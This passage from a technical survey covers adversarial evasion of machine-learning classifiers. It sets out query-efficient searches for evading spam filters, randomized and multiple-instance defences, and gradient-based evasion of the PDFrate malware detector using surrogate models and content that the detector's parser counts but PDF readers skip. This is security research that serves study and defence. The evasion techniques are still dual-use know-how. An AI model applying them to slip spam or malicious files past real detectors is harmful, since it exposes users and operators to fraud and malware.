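After the first six queries, the only direction left is to lower feature 1. Five more steps bring the bounds to within 1% of each other. In total, the attacker makes 14 queries and finds an input with a cost of about 1.005, when the minimum is 1. The attacker never learns the weights of features 2 and 3, only that changing either feature by 1.5 is not enough to evade the classifier.

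The guarantee for larger problems assumes the classifier gives the least helpful answers possible. With 100 features, there are 200 directions. If the classifier flags every corner at each of the 9 steps, the attacker can't drop any directions and makes 200 × 9 = 1,800 queries. In the best case, the search takes a little over 200 queries.

The attacker can start with less information. If no lower bound is known, the attacker tests a half, a quarter, a sixteenth and then a 256th of the cost of x⁻, and so on, until the classifier flags every remaining direction. (The 0.375 in the example comes from this search, as a sixteenth of 6.) An attacker without a passing input can work outwards in the same way, multiplying the lower bound by 2, 4, 16 and 256. But some lower bound above zero must exist. If the ideal instance is exactly on the boundary, inputs get through at costs arbitrarily close to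 zero, so no multiple of the minimum is a meaningful target.

Some features may be impossible to change, such as the link in an advertisement, and the attacker leaves them out of the search. Features that cost nothing to change are harder to handle. The lowest-cost evading input might require an enormous change to one of these features, or to a combination of them, and no bound on the cost limits how far away that input could be. Nelson and colleagues suggest assigning such features a small cost and repeating the search as that cost shrinks towards zero, but this is not guaranteed to work.

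### K-step search

Testing every direction at each step is wasteful if the flagged region is about equally wide in all directions, because queries in different directions then tend to return the same answer and the attacker can drop very few directions. Searching one direction to the end before starting the next avoids this problem but wastes queries on long, lopsided regions. K-step multi-line search is a compromise. The attacker takes K binary-search steps along one direction, which gives a much narrower pair of bounds, and then queries all the other directions at the lower bound.

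If the classifier flags them all, the narrow bounds hold for the whole problem, and the attacker has advanced K steps with one round of tests. If one evades detection, the attacker has found an evading input with a lower cost and can drop every direction that the classifier flagged at that cost, including the one just searched. Every round therefore either narrows the bounds or removes at least one direction.

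With 100 features and 9 steps, the best choice of K is √9 = 3. There can be at most three rounds that narrow the bounds, each with 3 queries along the chosen direction and 199 in the others, which makes 606. There can be at most 199 rounds that only remove directions. Each takes 3 queries along the chosen direction plus one for every direction it removes, so together they take at most 199 × 4 = 796. The total is 1,402. Nelson and colleagues give a slightly looser formula that is easier to use:

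number of queries ≤ L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) × 2n

For this example, the K-step formula gives a limit of 1,409 queries, compared with 1,800 for the plain search. The advantage grows with the precision the attacker wants. Getting within a millionth of the minimum takes 22 steps, for which the K-step search needs at most 2,222 queries and the plain search at most 4,400. For rough answers, the plain search has the better guarantee. Getting within 19% of the minimum takes only 4 steps, for which the plain search needs at most 800 queries, while the K-step formula gives a limit of 1,004.

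Nelson and colleagues also present K-step search as an improvement on Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers, because its query count grows with n√L instead of nL. For realistic problems, it saves few queries or even needs more. Lowd and Meek's method takes 900 queries for a hundred line searches of 9 queries each, plus some to set up each search, while K-step search takes 1,409. The K-step formula falls below nL only when L reaches about 23. The main advantage of K-step search is that it also works when the boundary is curved.

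For linear classifiers, the 2010 preprint of *Query Strategies* suggests halving the number of directions by moving each feature only towards its value in x⁻. This can miss the lowest-cost evasion. In the example above, suppose x⁻ is (0, 0, 0), which also gets through, and changing feature 1 costs four times as much as changing either of the others. The best evasion is to raise feature 2 by 2, at a cost of 2. The shortcut would try only lowering feature 2, which makes the score worse, and would end up with an input that costs 4.

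The corner test also applies to linear classifiers with more than two classes, such as a program that sorts mail into several folders. These classifiers calculate one score per class and choose the highest. The region for each class is convex, because an input belongs to it only if that class's score is higher than each of the others, and each comparison is linear. An attacker who only wants to get out of the spam folder is therefore escaping from a convex region. *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers* (Xiao, Stibor and Eckert, 2012) presents an efficient algorithm for approximating the best disguise against these classifiers and tests it on real data.

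### The fewest queries that could be enough

Nelson and colleagues prove that when the flagged region is convex, every algorithm needs at least n or L queries in the worst case, whichever is larger, so the number of queries must grow at least as fast as n + L.

A classifier that flags every query below the upper bound and passes every other shows why n queries are necessary. With three features, two queries and the ideal instance all lie on one plane. Off that plane, the attacker knows only that the classifier flags everything below the original lower bound. The flagged region could be a large ball, which makes x⁻ the best input available, or a thin, flat shape, with unflagged inputs much closer to the ideal instance at right angles to the plane. No single input is near-optimal in both cases. With n features, the same problem arises whenever the attacker has made fewer than n queries.

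The attacker needs at least L queries because, in the worst case, every answer leaves at least half of the remaining range, measured on a logarithmic scale.

In the example with 100 features, the lower limit is 100 queries and the K-step guarantee is 1,409. Nelson and colleagues listed closing this gap as an open problem in *Classifier Evasion*.

### When the passed region is convex

The corner test fails if the convex region is the one the classifier passes rather than the one it flags, as is the case for most anomaly detectors. Suppose the ideal instance is (0, 0) and the only inputs that get through are in a small disc around (0.5, 0.5). The corners of every cost ball lie on the axes, so the classifier flags them all, even though (0.5, 0.5) gets through at a cost of 1.

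The attacker still does a binary search on the cost, but needs another way to find out whether the passed region and the cost ball overlap. Nelson and colleagues use a method that Dimitris Bertsimas and Santosh Vempala published in 2004, which repeatedly cuts the passed region down:

1. Collect random points from the passed region by a random walk. From a point that gets through, choose a random direction, jump to a random point on that line that also gets through, and repeat.
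2. If any of the points costs C or less, the regions overlap, and the attacker has a better evading input.
3. Otherwise, average the points to estimate the center of the region. Cut the region in two through the center and throw away the half that cannot contain anything cheaper than the center.
4. Go back to the first step with the half that is left.

The attacker knows the cost function, so they can work out where to cut without any queries. Suppose the ideal instance is (0, 0) and both features have weight 1, so that the cost of a point is |x₁| + |x₂|. A center at (2, 1) then has a cost of 3, and the attacker discards every point with x₁ + x₂ > 3. Each of those points has a cost above 3, because |x₁| + |x₂| is never less than x₁ + x₂. In general, the cost function's slope at the center determines the cut.

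Each cut very probably removes at least a third of the region's volume. If the search has found no point in the overlap after a number of cuts roughly proportional to n, the remaining region is so small that the overlap is almost certainly empty, and C becomes the new lower bound.

The random walk works poorly in a long, thin region, because most random directions run into the sides after a short distance. The attacker therefore first makes on the order of n⁴ queries to find out how the region is stretched, then uses points from earlier rounds to choose directions that match the region's shape.

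The number of queries is polynomial but very large. There are about n cuts, each cut needs about n random points, and each point takes about n³ steps of the walk, for a total of about n⁵ queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. That is 100,000 queries for 10 features and 10 billion for 100 features. Sending 10 billion queries would cost between $1 million and $5 million at 2010 spam prices.

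Later work on optimization greatly reduced the number of queries needed. *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles*, by Yin Tat Lee, Aaron Sidford and Santosh Vempala (2018), gives an algorithm that minimizes a convex function over a convex region with on the order of n² queries, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If n is 100 features, n² is 10,000. The attacker's problem has the same form, provided the attacker knows an input that gets through and is some distance from the boundary. Nelson and colleagues also assume this.

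Unlike multi-line search, the random-walk method has a small probability of failing. Nelson and colleagues did not know whether a method without randomness could also succeed with polynomially many queries. An attacker who does not know which of the two regions is convex can run both searches, and the total number of queries is still polynomial.

### Euclidean costs

The results depend heavily on how the attacker measures cost. Euclidean cost is straight-line distance, √(∑ᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢᴬ)²) if every feature has a weight of 1. Changing 100 features by 1 each then has a cost of 10, the same as changing one feature by 10, whereas under the sum of changes the cost would be 100. Euclidean cost suits an attacker who can hide many small changes more easily than one large one.

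If the flagged region is convex and the cost is Euclidean, Nelson and colleagues prove that in the worst case every algorithm needs at least

( (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1) )^((n − 2)/2)

queries to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, unless the starting bounds are already that close. For a factor of 2, the expression is (4/3)^((n − 2)/2). This is about 1.3 million for 100 features and about 10⁶² for 1,000. To get within 1% of the minimum with 100 features takes more than 10⁸³ queries, compared with 1,409 at most when the cost is the sum of changes.

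The reason is that a Euclidean cost ball has no corners. Suppose the classifier flags every point closer than a distance R to the ball's center and passes everything else. Each flagged query shows the attacker that one point is flagged, and convexity extends this only to the points between flagged ones. If the attacker has made queries in just a few directions, the region that must be flagged is a flat-sided shape inside the ball. The passed region could extend inward to any of these sides, so there could be a passing point closer than R.

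To rule out any evasion at a distance below R/2, the attacker needs a flagged query within 60 degrees of every direction. On a circle, three evenly spaced queries are enough. With many features, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so each query covers only a tiny fraction of them. Covering the whole sphere takes at least (1/sin 60°)ⁿ⁻² queries, or (4/3)^((n − 2)/2).

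An attacker can still find a rough answer with few queries. Querying only the 2n directions along the axes, as before, gives a result within a factor of about √n of the Euclidean minimum, or about 10 for 100 features.

Nelson and colleagues analyze a family of cost functions that raise each change to a power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives the sum of changes, and p = 2 gives Euclidean cost. As p grows, the largest change has more influence on the cost, and in the limit it is the only one that counts.

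| Cost function | Convex flagged region | Convex passed region |
|---|---|---|
| p below 1 | polynomial, by testing corners | hard in general, because the cost is not convex |
| sum of changes (p = 1) | polynomial, by testing corners | polynomial, by random walk |
| Euclidean (p = 2) | exponential for any fixed factor | polynomial, by random walk |
| largest single change | exponential for any factor below 2 | polynomial, by random walk |

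Only the sum of changes has a polynomial method in both columns. The exponential entries offer an operator little reassurance, because the attacker chooses the cost function. A spammer who cannot find the best message under Euclidean cost can look for the best one under the sum of changes and may be satisfied with it.

### Combinations of linear classifiers with yes/no features

These searches move along straight lines, so they need continuous features. In *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers*, Stevens and Lowd (2013) studied filters that combine several linear classifiers with yes/no features. They proved that evading such a filter can take exponentially many queries, although a single linear classifier with yes/no features is always ACRE 2-learnable under uniform costs.

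Two linear classifiers are enough to cause the problem. Suppose both calculate the same score, but one flags messages that score above zero and the other flags those that score below zero. "Cheap" has a weight of 2, "meeting" and "regards" have a weight of −1 each, and every other word has a weight of 3. Only an empty message and "cheap meeting regards" score exactly zero and get past both classifiers. An operator can build such a pair for any secret set of k words by giving one word in the set a weight of k − 1, the others −1 each, and every word outside the set a weight of k.

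An attacker who knows only that the empty message gets through has to guess the secret message, as in the counterexample Lowd and Meek built from a logical formula.

Stevens and Lowd also found that evasion is efficient again if the classifiers use separate sets of features. For example, one classifier might score only the words in the subject line and the other only the words in the body, with the filter blocking a message if either flags it. The attacker starts with a delivered message, keeps its subject line and searches for a good body. Since the subject line is acceptable, the filter's answers depend only on the body classifier. The attacker then keeps the new body and searches for a good subject line. Each part takes at most twice as many changes as necessary, so the whole message does too. On his website, Lowd says the paper shows that nonlinear classifiers can also be vulnerable to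 such attacks.

### What the bounds leave open about ordinary classifiers

An exponential lower bound means that some classifiers in a family are hard to evade, but others in that family may be easy. The Euclidean bound is for the family of classifiers with a convex flagged region, which includes linear classifiers. But an attacker can measure a linear classifier's weights with about n line searches and then calculate the nearest passing input. The proof instead uses a classifier that no operator would deliberately build, whose flagged region is a ball centered on the attacker's ideal instance.

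The attacker in the proof also has a stricter goal than a real one may have. If the flagged region is a ball, every direction is equally good and x⁻ is already optimal. The attacker makes all those queries only to confirm that no other input that evades the classifier has a lower adversarial cost. A spammer whose message gets through and sells the product has little reason to check. *Classifier Evasion* notes that lower bounds on the MAC are usually harder to obtain than upper bounds. It suggests that an attacker with similar training data could train a surrogate, work out its MAC without making any queries, and use that as a first estimate of the target's MAC, but it leaves open how close the two values would be.

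The efficient algorithms have the opposite limitation, because they cover only convex-inducing classifiers. Many popular classifiers are not convex-inducing, such as the support vector machine (SVM) with a nonlinear kernel, whose boundary is flat in a transformed set of features but can curve in and out in the original ones. Finding a low-cost input in the transformed features may not help, because the attacker's cost applies to the original ones. However, the boundary depends only on certain training examples, called support vectors, and an attacker who could find them could reconstruct the classifier. In 2010 Nelson and colleagues did not know whether any family of nonlinear SVMs was ε-IMAC searchable.

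They did not expect a general method to exist for classifiers with arbitrary boundaries. If the region that the classifier passes has many separate pieces, one of them could be very close to the ideal instance without queries elsewhere revealing it. Even a single connected region may have many points where every small change moves the input further from the ideal instance or gets it flagged, and a step-by-step search can get stuck at any of them. An attacker who gets stuck still has an input that passes, but the theory does not predict how much further it will be from the ideal instance than the best passing input when the classifier is trained on real data.

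Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, later studied classifiers produced by a known learning algorithm. They asked how many queries an attacker needs to do about as well as one who knows the classifier completely. Their lower bound on this number depends on the entropy of the decision boundary, a measure of how uncertain the boundary is to someone who has not seen it. The attacker has more to find out if training could have produced many very different boundaries. They used the bound to prove meaningful security guarantees for two classical learning algorithms, but only on two synthetic tasks.

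## Noisy and randomised filters as a defence, 2005 to 2014

A spam filter reveals little to an attacker because it returns only one of two classes, with no confidence score. An operator can reveal even less by making the answers unreliable, or can build a filter that the usual attacks barely affect.

Lowd and Meek considered unreliable answers as a defence in 2005 and did not expect them to help much. Inconsistent answers would defeat their algorithms as written. FindWitness, for example, stops at the first message the filter flags, so one wrong answer can stop it in the wrong place. But if the filter errs with a fixed probability, the attacker can send each test message several times and take the majority answer.

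### Averaging out the errors

Suppose each answer is wrong with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. If the attacker sends a message three times, the majority is wrong when at least two answers are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. With five copies, at least three must be wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

Five copies of each message are therefore enough for 99% confidence in one answer. But an average First-N attack on naive Bayes makes 3,083 queries, so an error rate of 0.86% would leave about 26 wrong answers. To be 99% sure that all 3,083 answers are right, the attacker has to send each message 21 times. That takes about 65,000 emails, fewer than the 100,000 that Lowd and Meek considered reasonable for a large campaign.

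A noisier filter would take more queries to reverse engineer. If 40% of answers were wrong, the attacker would need about 130 copies of a message for 99% confidence in a single answer, but nobody would want to use such a filter. Even 10% noise would make a filter much less useful. The filters in the Hotmail experiments flagged 10% of legitimate mail, and reversing a random tenth of their decisions would raise that to 18% and deliver a tenth of the spam they had caught.

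The operator could protect legitimate mail by reversing only decisions to block. This helps the attacker, because every "blocked" answer is then correct. A message that the filter would otherwise block has only a 1% chance of getting through twice in a row, so the attacker needs to send only two copies instead of five.

### Errors that stay the same

Averaging works only if each copy of a message gets a fresh error. An operator could calculate the error from the message itself with a secret key, so that the same message always gets the same answer. Sending it again would reveal nothing new. The attacker would have to send slightly different messages, for example with a different neutral word in each, and take the majority answer.

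Fixed errors make the boundary harder to learn but evasion much easier. A spammer can add one dictionary word to a blocked advertisement in 23,000 ways. If the filter wrongly lets through 10% of the messages it should block, about 2,300 of those versions will be delivered, whatever the words' weights. A spammer who tries 44 versions has a 99% chance of getting at least one delivered. The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) falls to a single added word, and the successful message gets through every time, to every account behind the same filter.

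Lowd and Meek found it more interesting to add errors mainly near the threshold, where the attacker's most informative queries are. They saw that this might help the attacker, because the error rate would then depend on the score. In the invented example from the first section, the filter blocks "cheap pills order now" both without "meeting" (a score of 4.6) and with it (3.5). Suppose a noisy filter lets through 2% of messages that score 4.6 and 20% of those that score 3.5. A spammer who sends each version 50 times can expect about one delivery of the first and ten of the second, and so learns that adding "meeting" is useful. Lowd and Meek also objected that such noise deliberately makes the filter worse.

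### Switching between two filters

An operator can also randomize without making deliberate mistakes, by training several good filters and choosing one at random for each message. Vorobeychik and Li analyzed this defense in 2014. They first showed that an attacker can efficiently copy any single filter that the defender could efficiently learn, by running the same learning algorithm on the filter's decisions. The attacker's task is easier than the defender's because the algorithm can learn a rule that fits those decisions perfectly, namely the filter itself, while there may be no such rule for real spam.

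With two filters, no single rule can match all the decisions. Let Δ be the share of messages on which the filters disagree, and p the probability that the defender uses the less accurate one. The attacker's best single guess is a copy of whichever filter the defender uses more often. This guess is wrong only when the other filter handles a message on which the two disagree, so its error rate is

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

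The table applies Vorobeychik and Li's formulas to an invented example in which one filter is wrong on 2% of mail, the other is wrong on 5%, and the two disagree on 6%. The last two columns are for two kinds of attack that Vorobeychik and Li distinguish.

| Use of the less accurate filter | Defender's errors without an attack | Errors in the attacker's copy | Success of a targeted attack | Defender's errors under an indiscriminate attack |
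|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 2% | 0% | 100% | 21.6% |
| 25% of messages | 2.75% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 22.2% |
| 50% of messages | 3.5% | 3% | 97% | 22.8% |

In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts one input to evade one of the two filters. The input always evades that filter, and Vorobeychik and Li assume that it evades the other with probability 1 − Δ. The attacker targets the more frequently used filter, so the defender does best by using both equally often. The filters' ordinary error rates make no difference, because the attacker has chosen an input that the targeted filter gets wrong.

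In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tampers with a broad range of inputs and cannot pick one that suits a particular filter. The last column assumes that the tampering affects 20% of inputs and that the defender gets all of those wrong. Randomizing doesn't reduce those errors and adds mistakes on the other inputs, so the defender should use only the more accurate filter. Vorobeychik and Li found one main exception, when one filter is much harder to tamper with than the other. Using both equally often may then persuade the attacker to attack the harder one.

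They were surprised that the best policy was usually one of these two extremes, because they had expected the defender to shift gradually towards the better filter. It happens because every column in the table changes in a straight line. If using the less accurate filter a little is worthwhile, using it more is better still, up to half the time. Beyond that point, the attacker switches to copying or attacking that filter. The best policy is also one of the two extremes when the defender only weighs the attacker's copying errors against its own. With these figures, equal use is best if the defender gives the copying errors more than a third of the total weight.

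Vorobeychik and Li suggested that most spam is closer to an indiscriminate attack, while spear phishing (fraudulent email written for a particular victim) is closer to a targeted one. If so, their advice to the operator of an ordinary spam filter is not to randomize at all.

Even against targeted attacks, the gain in the table is only three percentage points. It could be larger only if the filters disagreed more, but two accurate filters cannot disagree often, because at least one must be wrong whenever they do. The model therefore implies that a pair of filters that is more accurate on ordinary mail does worse under a targeted attack. Vorobeychik and Li took this result as a sign that a model with only targeted attacks is too narrow, not as a reason to use bad filters.

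They also tested the copying part on email from the energy company Enron, using naive Bayes and a support vector machine (SVM). They divided the features into two sets, trained a filter on each, and switched between the filters at random. This made the attacker's copy less accurate, but the effect shrank as they trained the filters on more mail and the two became more alike.

An experiment with actual evasion gave a more encouraging result than the model. Colbaugh and Glass (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, compared a single spam filter with random switching between two filters. On ordinary mail, the single filter was right 98.4% of the time and the pair 96.2%. On mail that included disguised spam, the single filter's accuracy fell to 66.1% and the pair's to 86.8%. The model's assumption about failed attacks may explain part of the difference between its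 result and the experiment's. Two filters that agree on 94% of ordinary mail may agree less often on messages written to fool one of them, particularly if they look at different words.

A filter can also keep one scoring rule and vary its threshold at random. With a linear classifier and continuous features, the evading message closest to what the attacker wants to send scores exactly at the threshold, so a small random change in the threshold decides whether it gets through. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* analyzes this choice of threshold as a game in which false alarms also count against the detector.

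### Drawing the weights at random

*Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2014) replaced the pair of filters with an unlimited supply. Like the spam filters in the Hotmail experiments, a linear SVM consists of weights and a threshold, but its training places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes the defense as adding bell-shaped (Gaussian) random noise to these weights. An optimization program sets the shape of the noise so that the weights vary as much as possible while the classifier remains accurate. The problem is convex, so standard methods can find the best solution.

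The noise can be large without doing much harm because some changes to the weights hardly affect real mail. If "cheap" and "pills" always occur together, raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 doesn't change the score of any ordinary message. A spammer who tests the words separately would get misleading results.

If each weight in the invented filter varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.4, the score of a disguised message with m words has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √m.

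| Message | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance that the filter flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap pills order now | 4.6 | 0.80 | 98% |
| the same, plus "meeting" and "regards" | 2.6 | 0.98 | 34% |
| the same, plus "thanks" | 2.2 | 1.06 | 22% |

The two added words get the message past the fixed filter, but the randomised filter still catches it about a third of the time. The spammer has to add more words to make delivery likely, which raises the adversarial cost.

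In the experiments, the attacker queried the randomized classifier and learned a set of weights from its answers, then used those weights to craft evading inputs. The learned weights were far from the average weights of the SVM. Evasion became less successful, but on some data sets the success rate fell only from 80% to 65%. Miller and colleagues think this is because the defense keeps every random version of the classifier accurate, so most of the answers the attacker receives are correct and make good training data. They also object that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues never showed that the attacker fails to learn a good classifier. Weights that differ from the average can still separate spam from legitimate mail.

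### Judging a message in parts

In 2008, Jorgensen and colleagues changed how the filter combines evidence rather than randomising its answers. Their filter flags a message if any one part of it looks like spam. The method, called multiple-instance learning, comes from drug research, where a molecule can take several shapes and is useful if at least one of them binds to the target.

The filter calculates a probability pⱼ that part j is spam, using logistic regression, and combines the parts:

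P(spam) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − pⱼ)

If a message has a spammy part with a spam probability of 0.95, a neutral part with 0.10 and a legitimate-looking part with 0.02, the probability that the whole message is spam is 1 − 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 95.6%. If the spammer adds enough good words to lower the last part's probability to 0.001, the total is still 95.5%. The filter learns its weights through this formula from labels for whole messages, so the parts need no labels.

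Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of dividing a message:

- Split-half cuts it in the middle.
- Split-term sorts its words into spammy, neutral and legitimate groups, according to how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate training mail.
- Split-projection compares it with an average spam message and an average legitimate one, and keeps the component that points towards each.
- Split-subtraction subtracts each of those two averages from it.

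They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam and set each filter so that 90% of the mail it flagged was spam.

| Filter | Spam caught, no added words | Spam caught, 500 words added to half |
|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Split-half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Split-projection | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Split-subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Logistic regression, no splitting | 98.6% | 56.7% |
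| SVM, no splitting | 98.4% | 53.1% |

Only split-term held up well, and it caught slightly less ordinary spam than the filters without splitting. Split-half, which cuts a message in two, works when the good words sit in one block at the end, but a long enough block spills into both halves. Jorgensen and colleagues also attacked split-half directly by putting three good words before and after every six words of the advertisement, which reduced the share of spam it caught to 50.6%.

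In a harsher test, the attacker knew the training mail and the filter's 500 features, and added every good word among those features to all the spam. The filters without splitting caught less than 6% of it. Split-term caught 74.3%, but almost a quarter of the mail it flagged was now legitimate, and Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. Added words had no effect on a version of split-term that used only the spammy words, but it caught at most 75.7% of spam. The closeness of the two detection rates suggests that split-term normally gets some of its accuracy from the absence of good words, and loses this when the attacker adds them all.

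### Attackers who adapt

Miller and colleagues call an attack reactive if it exploits knowledge of the defense, and they cite several such attacks that beat defenses built without a particular attacker in mind. Dritsoula and colleagues (2017) complain that many proposed defenses ignore the attacker's ability to adapt. Lowd and Meek made an argument about noise but did not test it. Their retraining experiment and the adjusted filter of Dalvi and colleagues both covered only an attacker who did not respond to the defense. Vorobeychik and Li let the attacker choose which of two filters to attack, but not target both at once. They acknowledged that an input that fools both would always succeed, but set this case aside because it was unclear how hard such an input is to find.

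Repeated queries make it easier to find a message that fools both filters. If the defender switches between two filters with equal probability, a message that fools only one of them gets through half the time. The chance that it gets through seven times in a row is 1 in 128, so a spammer who sees seven deliveries can be more than 99% sure that the message fools both. With seven times as many queries, the spammer can therefore treat the random pair as one fixed filter that blocks a message if either filter would. Stevens and Lowd showed in 2013 that such a combination of two linear classifiers can take exponentially many queries to evade when the classifiers share features, but is easy to evade when they use separate features. Vorobeychik and Li's test filters used separate features. Switching between such filters would still force the spammer to change more words, since the message has to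 fool both.

Split-term faces a similar problem, because its groups of words are also separate sets of features. Nobody in these experiments queried it to find out which words it treated as signs of spam. It also protects only against added words. Jorgensen and colleagues did not study disguised spellings. A spammer who wrote "pills" in a form the filter did not recognize would have removed the evidence from the one group of words that could identify the message as spam.

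## Query attacks on detectors in use, 2013 to 2016

In their 2010 preprint, Nelson and colleagues warned that a real attacker would have to overcome several obstacles before using their search methods. The attacker may know only some of the features, and the answers may be noisy or partly hidden. Every query also has to be a real email or file, so an attacker who finds promising feature values still has to build a working email or file that matches them. Nelson and colleagues also noted that attackers can avoid suspicion by spreading their queries over several accounts or sending them slowly.

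Much of the research that tested these obstacles used malicious PDF files. A PDF file is a collection of objects, such as pages, fonts, images and small programs, labeled with keywords. A malicious PDF typically contains a program that exploits a flaw in the reader software. Several detectors of the time examined the file's structure, such as how often each keyword occurred, rather than that program. Damaging one object may stop a malicious PDF from working, whereas a spam message with a few odd words added still advertises its product.

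### Following the slope of a surrogate

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, changed the attacker's goal. Lowd and Meek's attacker wants the cheapest input that passes, but an operator can easily block an input that only just passes by moving the threshold slightly. The new attacker fixes a budget B and looks for the input within that budget that seems most legitimate:

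minimize ĝ(x) subject to a(x) ≤ B

Here a(x) is the adversarial cost and ĝ(x) is the attacker's estimate of the classifier's score. An attacker with full knowledge uses the real score. One with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier, but has to estimate the score with a surrogate:

1. Collect a sample of ordinary malicious and legitimate inputs.
2. Submit them to the target and record the answers.
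3. Train a surrogate on those answers.
4. Starting from the ideal instance, repeatedly make the small change that lowers the surrogate's score fastest, without exceeding the budget. This is called gradient descent.

All the queries are in the second step, and they are ordinary files, so the attacker does not have to build strange inputs just to ask about them. The method also works on curved boundaries, as long as the score changes smoothly. But it comes with no guarantee. The descent can stop at an input that the classifier still flags, if every small change from there would raise the score. It can also wander into a region that contains none of the surrogate's training data, where the surrogate's score means little. To prevent this, Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate inputs:

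minimize ĝ(x) − λ · p̂(x) subject to a(x) ≤ B

The function p̂(x) estimates how closely legitimate inputs cluster around x, and λ sets how much this counts.

They tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files, using half of the files to train each detector. The detectors classified a file by how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in it, and each detector flagged 0.5% of legitimate files. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing an object can corrupt the file. They measured the size of a change by the number of keywords added. An attacker with limited knowledge trained the surrogate on only 100 files.

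An attacker with full knowledge could almost always evade a linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The direction of steepest descent for a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the same keyword, much as Lowd and Meek's attacker changes only one feature. An SVM with a nonlinear kernel was harder to evade. Neural networks seemed much more robust at first only because their scores barely change far from the boundary, which left the descent without a slope to follow. The similarity term supplied a direction and made the attack work much better on neural networks, though it only slowed the attack on linear SVMs.

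Attackers with limited knowledge did only slightly worse than those with full knowledge. Biggio and colleagues got similar results when they trained the surrogate on the files' true classes instead of the target's answers, because the target had classified nearly all of the files correctly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a surrogate trained on similar data can guide an attack, which Nelson and colleagues had left open in 2010, but weak evidence that queries help.

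*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a 2018 survey of attacks on PDF detectors, describes the attack by Biggio and colleagues as the first of these to use optimization, where earlier attempts had relied on rules of thumb. The attack produced only lists of keyword counts. Biggio and colleagues considered it straightforward to turn those lists back into PDF files but did not build any.

### The PDFrate service

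In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) built actual PDF files to evade detection and submitted them to PDFrate, an online research service where anyone could upload PDFs. Its classifier was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each of which classified a file through a series of tests on its features. The service returned the percentage of trees that classified the file as malicious, not just a yes or no.

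PDFrate used 202 features, and its makers had publicly described 135 of them, about two thirds. Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt those 135 from the descriptions and checked their work against details that the service displayed about test files. Their software could alter 68 features, about a third of the total, though it could only increase 33 of them.

They then varied what else the attacker knew. PDFrate's makers had trained one of its models on 10,000 files from a public collection, which an attacker could download. An attacker without those files trained a surrogate on 10,000 other files from a virus-scanning service and web searches. An attacker who did not know that PDFrate used a random forest trained an SVM instead.

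The attacker had two methods. The first was to copy the feature values of a legitimate file into the malicious one, repeat this with 30 legitimate files, and keep the version that did best against the surrogate. The second was the gradient method of Biggio and colleagues. It needs a score that changes smoothly, which a random forest does not have, so the attacker could use it only with an SVM surrogate.

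The starting point was 100 malicious files that PDFrate had already seen in training. It gave 97 of them a score of 100%.

| Known besides the features | More successful attack | Median PDFrate score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | gradient method | 34% |
| type of classifier | copying (the only one possible) | 37% |
| training files | gradient method | 29% |
| both | copying (the only one possible) | 28% |

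PDFrate had no official threshold, but at 50%, at least three quarters of the files in every row would have passed. Attackers who knew everything lowered the median score by only six points more than those who knew only the features.

The attack could work even with an inaccurate surrogate. The SVM trained on other files classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, yet the attack that used it lowered the median score to 34%. An inaccurate surrogate was less useful for predicting whether an attack would work. A random forest trained on other files gave the altered files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%. When the forest was trained on PDFrate's training files, its median was 29% and PDFrate's was 28%.

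The attacks on PDFrate made little use of queries, although it would have answered them. Šrndić and Laskov prepared every file offline and submitted only the finished versions, 100 for each attack, because an operator might notice repeated probing. They chose a model that the operators did not seem to retrain, so the study does not show how long such an attack would keep working against one that is retrained.

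Smutz and Stavrou, who made PDFrate, had proposed defending it by altering some of the malicious training files in the way they expected attackers to. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked well against exactly the expected attack, but accuracy fell below 10% against a different one. The retraining experiment on the Hotmail filters had tested only the expected attack.

### Feature values that no file can have

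The gradient method treats the features as independent numbers, but in a real file they depend on one another, and some values are impossible. The table shows the result for one of the 100 files.

| Feature | Original file | Requested by the attack | Finished file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |
| Length of the author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| JavaScript keywords | 3 | 0 | 3 |
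| Page keywords | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| Position of the first form keyword, as a share of the file | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.007 |

The target file size was negative, which is impossible. The length of the author's name missed its target of 0 because the targets for its capitals, lowercase letters, digits and other characters, which are counted separately, added up to 11. The software could add JavaScript keywords but not remove them. The form keyword stayed where it was, but the file grew almost tenfold, so the keyword's relative position changed.

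Multi-line search, which changes one feature and holds the rest fixed, could not run on such files without modification. Šrndić and Laskov instead made all the changes at once and accepted the resulting file, which was usually close enough to the intended one.

Šrndić and Laskov could make so many changes without breaking the malicious program only because PDFrate read files differently from PDF readers. PDFrate searched the raw bytes from beginning to end, while a reader uses the file's index to find the objects it needs. The added material was placed where PDFrate counted it but readers skipped it. The trick depends on this flaw in PDFrate's feature extraction, and they admit that the additions are trivial to detect for anyone who knows what to look for.

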